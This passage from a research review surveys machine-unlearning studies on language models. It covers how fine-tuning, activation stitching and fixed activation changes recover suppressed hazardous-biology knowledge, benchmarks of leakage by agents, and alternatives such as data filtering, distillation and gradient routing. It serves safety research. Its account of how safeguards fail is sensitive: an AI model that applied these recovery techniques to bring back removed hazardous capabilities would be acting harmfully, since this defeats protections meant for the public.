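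Hazardous knowledge can seem to return in the same way. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, another LessWrong post, describes a test of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the version unlearned with RMU on data unrelated to biology raised its score on hazardous biology questions from 28% to 70%, close to the original model's 73%. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell slightly, so the model had not improved generally.

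Not all of the gains in the post are real recoveries. One gradient-ascent version doubled its biology score, but its general-knowledge score doubled too, which suggests that the fine-tuning had repaired a broken model. A different intervention, editing the models' activations, turned some wrong answers into right ones. When the post's author read samples of the models' explanations for these answers, only 40% to 47% supported the chosen answer, compared with 60% to 63% for questions that the same models had answered correctly all along. Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate how much usable knowledge is recovered, as well as how much was lost.

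### Stitching in the original model's activations

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, asked what an unlearned model could do if its early layers worked normally. They ran the original and the unlearned model on the same question, replaced all of the unlearned model's activations at a chosen layer with the original's, and let the unlearned model's remaining layers compute the output. This procedure, called activation stitching, in effect joins the original model's early layers to the unlearned model's late layers.

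Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 65% of 1,273 questions about hazardous biology correctly. Three unlearned versions were tested on the same questions. RMU and ELM had each changed only a few layers, while SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, had changed the whole model. Stitching brought all three versions back to about the original score.

The original model can answer the questions, so it might be passing the answers to the unlearned model. To check, Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order, so that the right answer might be D for the original model and B for the unlearned one.

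| Method | Unlearned model alone | Stitched | Reordered: original's letter | Reordered: unlearned model's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 31% | 66% | 64% | 12% |
| ELM | 24% | 63% | 63% | 12% |
| SimNPO | 46% | 65% | 64% | 11% |

The stitched model nearly always followed the original model's version of the question. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the original model's activations supply the recovered answer, and that stitching by itself does not show that the unlearned model kept any knowledge.

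Their caution is right, but the reordering test can't establish where the answers came from. The stitch replaces the activations at every position, so the later layers never receive the unlearned model's version of the question. Those layers would produce the original's letter whether the activations already contained the answer or contained only a clear copy of the question, from which the later layers computed the answer. In RMU, the layers after the edited ones are identical to the original's, so any facts in their weights are still there.

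A second set of tests is more informative because it did not use the original model. Sharma and Trivedi used the unlearned model alone to calculate a fixed change to its activations. This change raised the RMU model's score from 31% to 49% and the ELM model's from 24% to 39%, with no loss of general knowledge. Random changes of the same size had no effect. Like the edit that unlocked the password-locked models, the change was the same for every question, so it contained no answers. For SimNPO, the only change they report raised the score from 45% to 60% but required the original model.

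They also trained two kinds of linear probe on each model's activations. A probe for the letter of the right answer scored 33% on the RMU model, barely above chance, much like the probes in the original RMU paper. A probe that judged each option separately as correct or incorrect scored 48%, compared with 63% on the original model. The earlier probes therefore failed partly because of the kind of probe used. Some of the 48% may come from features that right answers tend to share, such as their wording. Comparing the result with that of a model that never learned the subject would show whether it does.

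Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the unlearned models retain only part of the knowledge, and that how much they retain depends on the method. This is a weaker result than Deeb and Roger's 88%, but a fixed change to one layer is also a much weaker tool than retraining. Neither result sets an upper limit on how much knowledge remains.

### Newer methods and a harder benchmark

A model that has forgotten a fact may still be able to infer it from other facts. For example, it might lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still know who their parents are. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) search a model for chains of facts that lead to the target, then remove enough of those facts to break every chain.

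To do this, they weight each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it and choose the set with the lowest total weight that breaks all the chains. Suppose the model's confidence is 90% that Arthur is Ron's father, 80% that Arthur is Ginny's father, 95% that Molly is Ron's mother, and 60% that Molly is Ginny's mother. Each parent provides one chain. Removing the two facts about Ginny breaks both chains with the lowest total weight, 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

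Wang and colleagues report much deeper forgetting than when they removed only the target facts, and less damage than when they removed every supporting fact. However, the model must also lose true and harmless facts, in this case who Ginny's parents are. The method prevents the model from inferring the answer, but it relies on existing unlearning algorithms to remove each fact. If those algorithms only suppress facts, the combined method suppresses more facts without removing any.

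In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested twenty published unlearning methods that change a model's weights. They taught models invented personal details, applied the methods, and then ran the models as agents. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared anywhere in the agent's work, including its written reasoning and its messages to tools. None of the twenty methods demonstrably removed the details. Some left them easy to extract, some ruined the agent, and others did not match a model retrained without the details. One method based on refusal training resisted every extraction attempt, but the researchers do not count this as removal because they could not verify that the knowledge was gone.

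Their benchmark also covers details that are not in the weights. When the agent found a person's date of birth in its prompt or in a database, standard unlearning tests detected no leak, but the agent revealed such details in 22% to 86% of queries. Changing the weights to remove a fact does not remove a copy of it from the input.

### Models that never had the knowledge

The alternative to removing knowledge is to build a model that doesn't have it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

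A model whose training data was filtered to exclude certain material is in effect a never-trained baseline for that material. It can still learn the material with enough training, but it has no earlier learning to speed this up. If unlearning had really removed the knowledge, an unlearned model should have been about as slow to retrain as a filtered one.

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot delete anything from a finished model. It also depends on finding the relevant text among billions of documents, and it removes useful science along with the dangerous material.

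Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried to get a similar result from a model that already had the knowledge. They first trained it to imitate the outputs of a model that had never had that knowledge. Even with this ideal target, a little fine-tuning brought the old abilities back, so a model can behave as if it had never learned something while its weights still encode the ability. When they then trained a new network from random weights on the outputs of an unlearned model, it learned the visible behaviour but not the hidden abilities.

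This works because the new network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it cannot learn what that model holds in its weights but never expresses. Small traces in the outputs could still transfer some knowledge, for instance if the unlearned model gives a suppressed answer a slightly higher probability than other answers it treats as wrong.

Training a new network takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tested a method that takes less. It adds heavy noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then retrains that copy on the unlearned model's outputs. More noise removes more of the hidden ability but takes more computing to repair. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the model made with the strongest setting resisted attempts to retrain the ability as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the computing.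 However, the noisy copy is not a completely fresh start, and Sharma and Trivedi cite a finding by Cloud and colleagues that a model can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated outputs when the learner began from the same weights.

Another approach is to control where a model stores knowledge during pretraining. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, text on a chosen topic updates only a reserved group of weights, because the training program sets the gradients for all the others to zero. Deleting the reserved weights after training should remove the model's knowledge of the topic. Developers could keep two versions of the model, for example a complete one for vetted researchers and a reduced one for the public.

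Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved form of this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removing biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Relearning the subject took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU. The method also worked better than filtering when some of the biology text was mislabelled. If a filter misses an article, its contents spread through the whole network, whereas a model with weights reserved for biology tends to store much of the missed article in those weights. Like filtering, the method requires developers to choose the topics before training, and experiments at this scale don't show how cleanly a much larger model would separate them.

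A model can use information that is missing from its weights if that information appears in its prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still do this with hazardous information, for example when a search tool supplied it.
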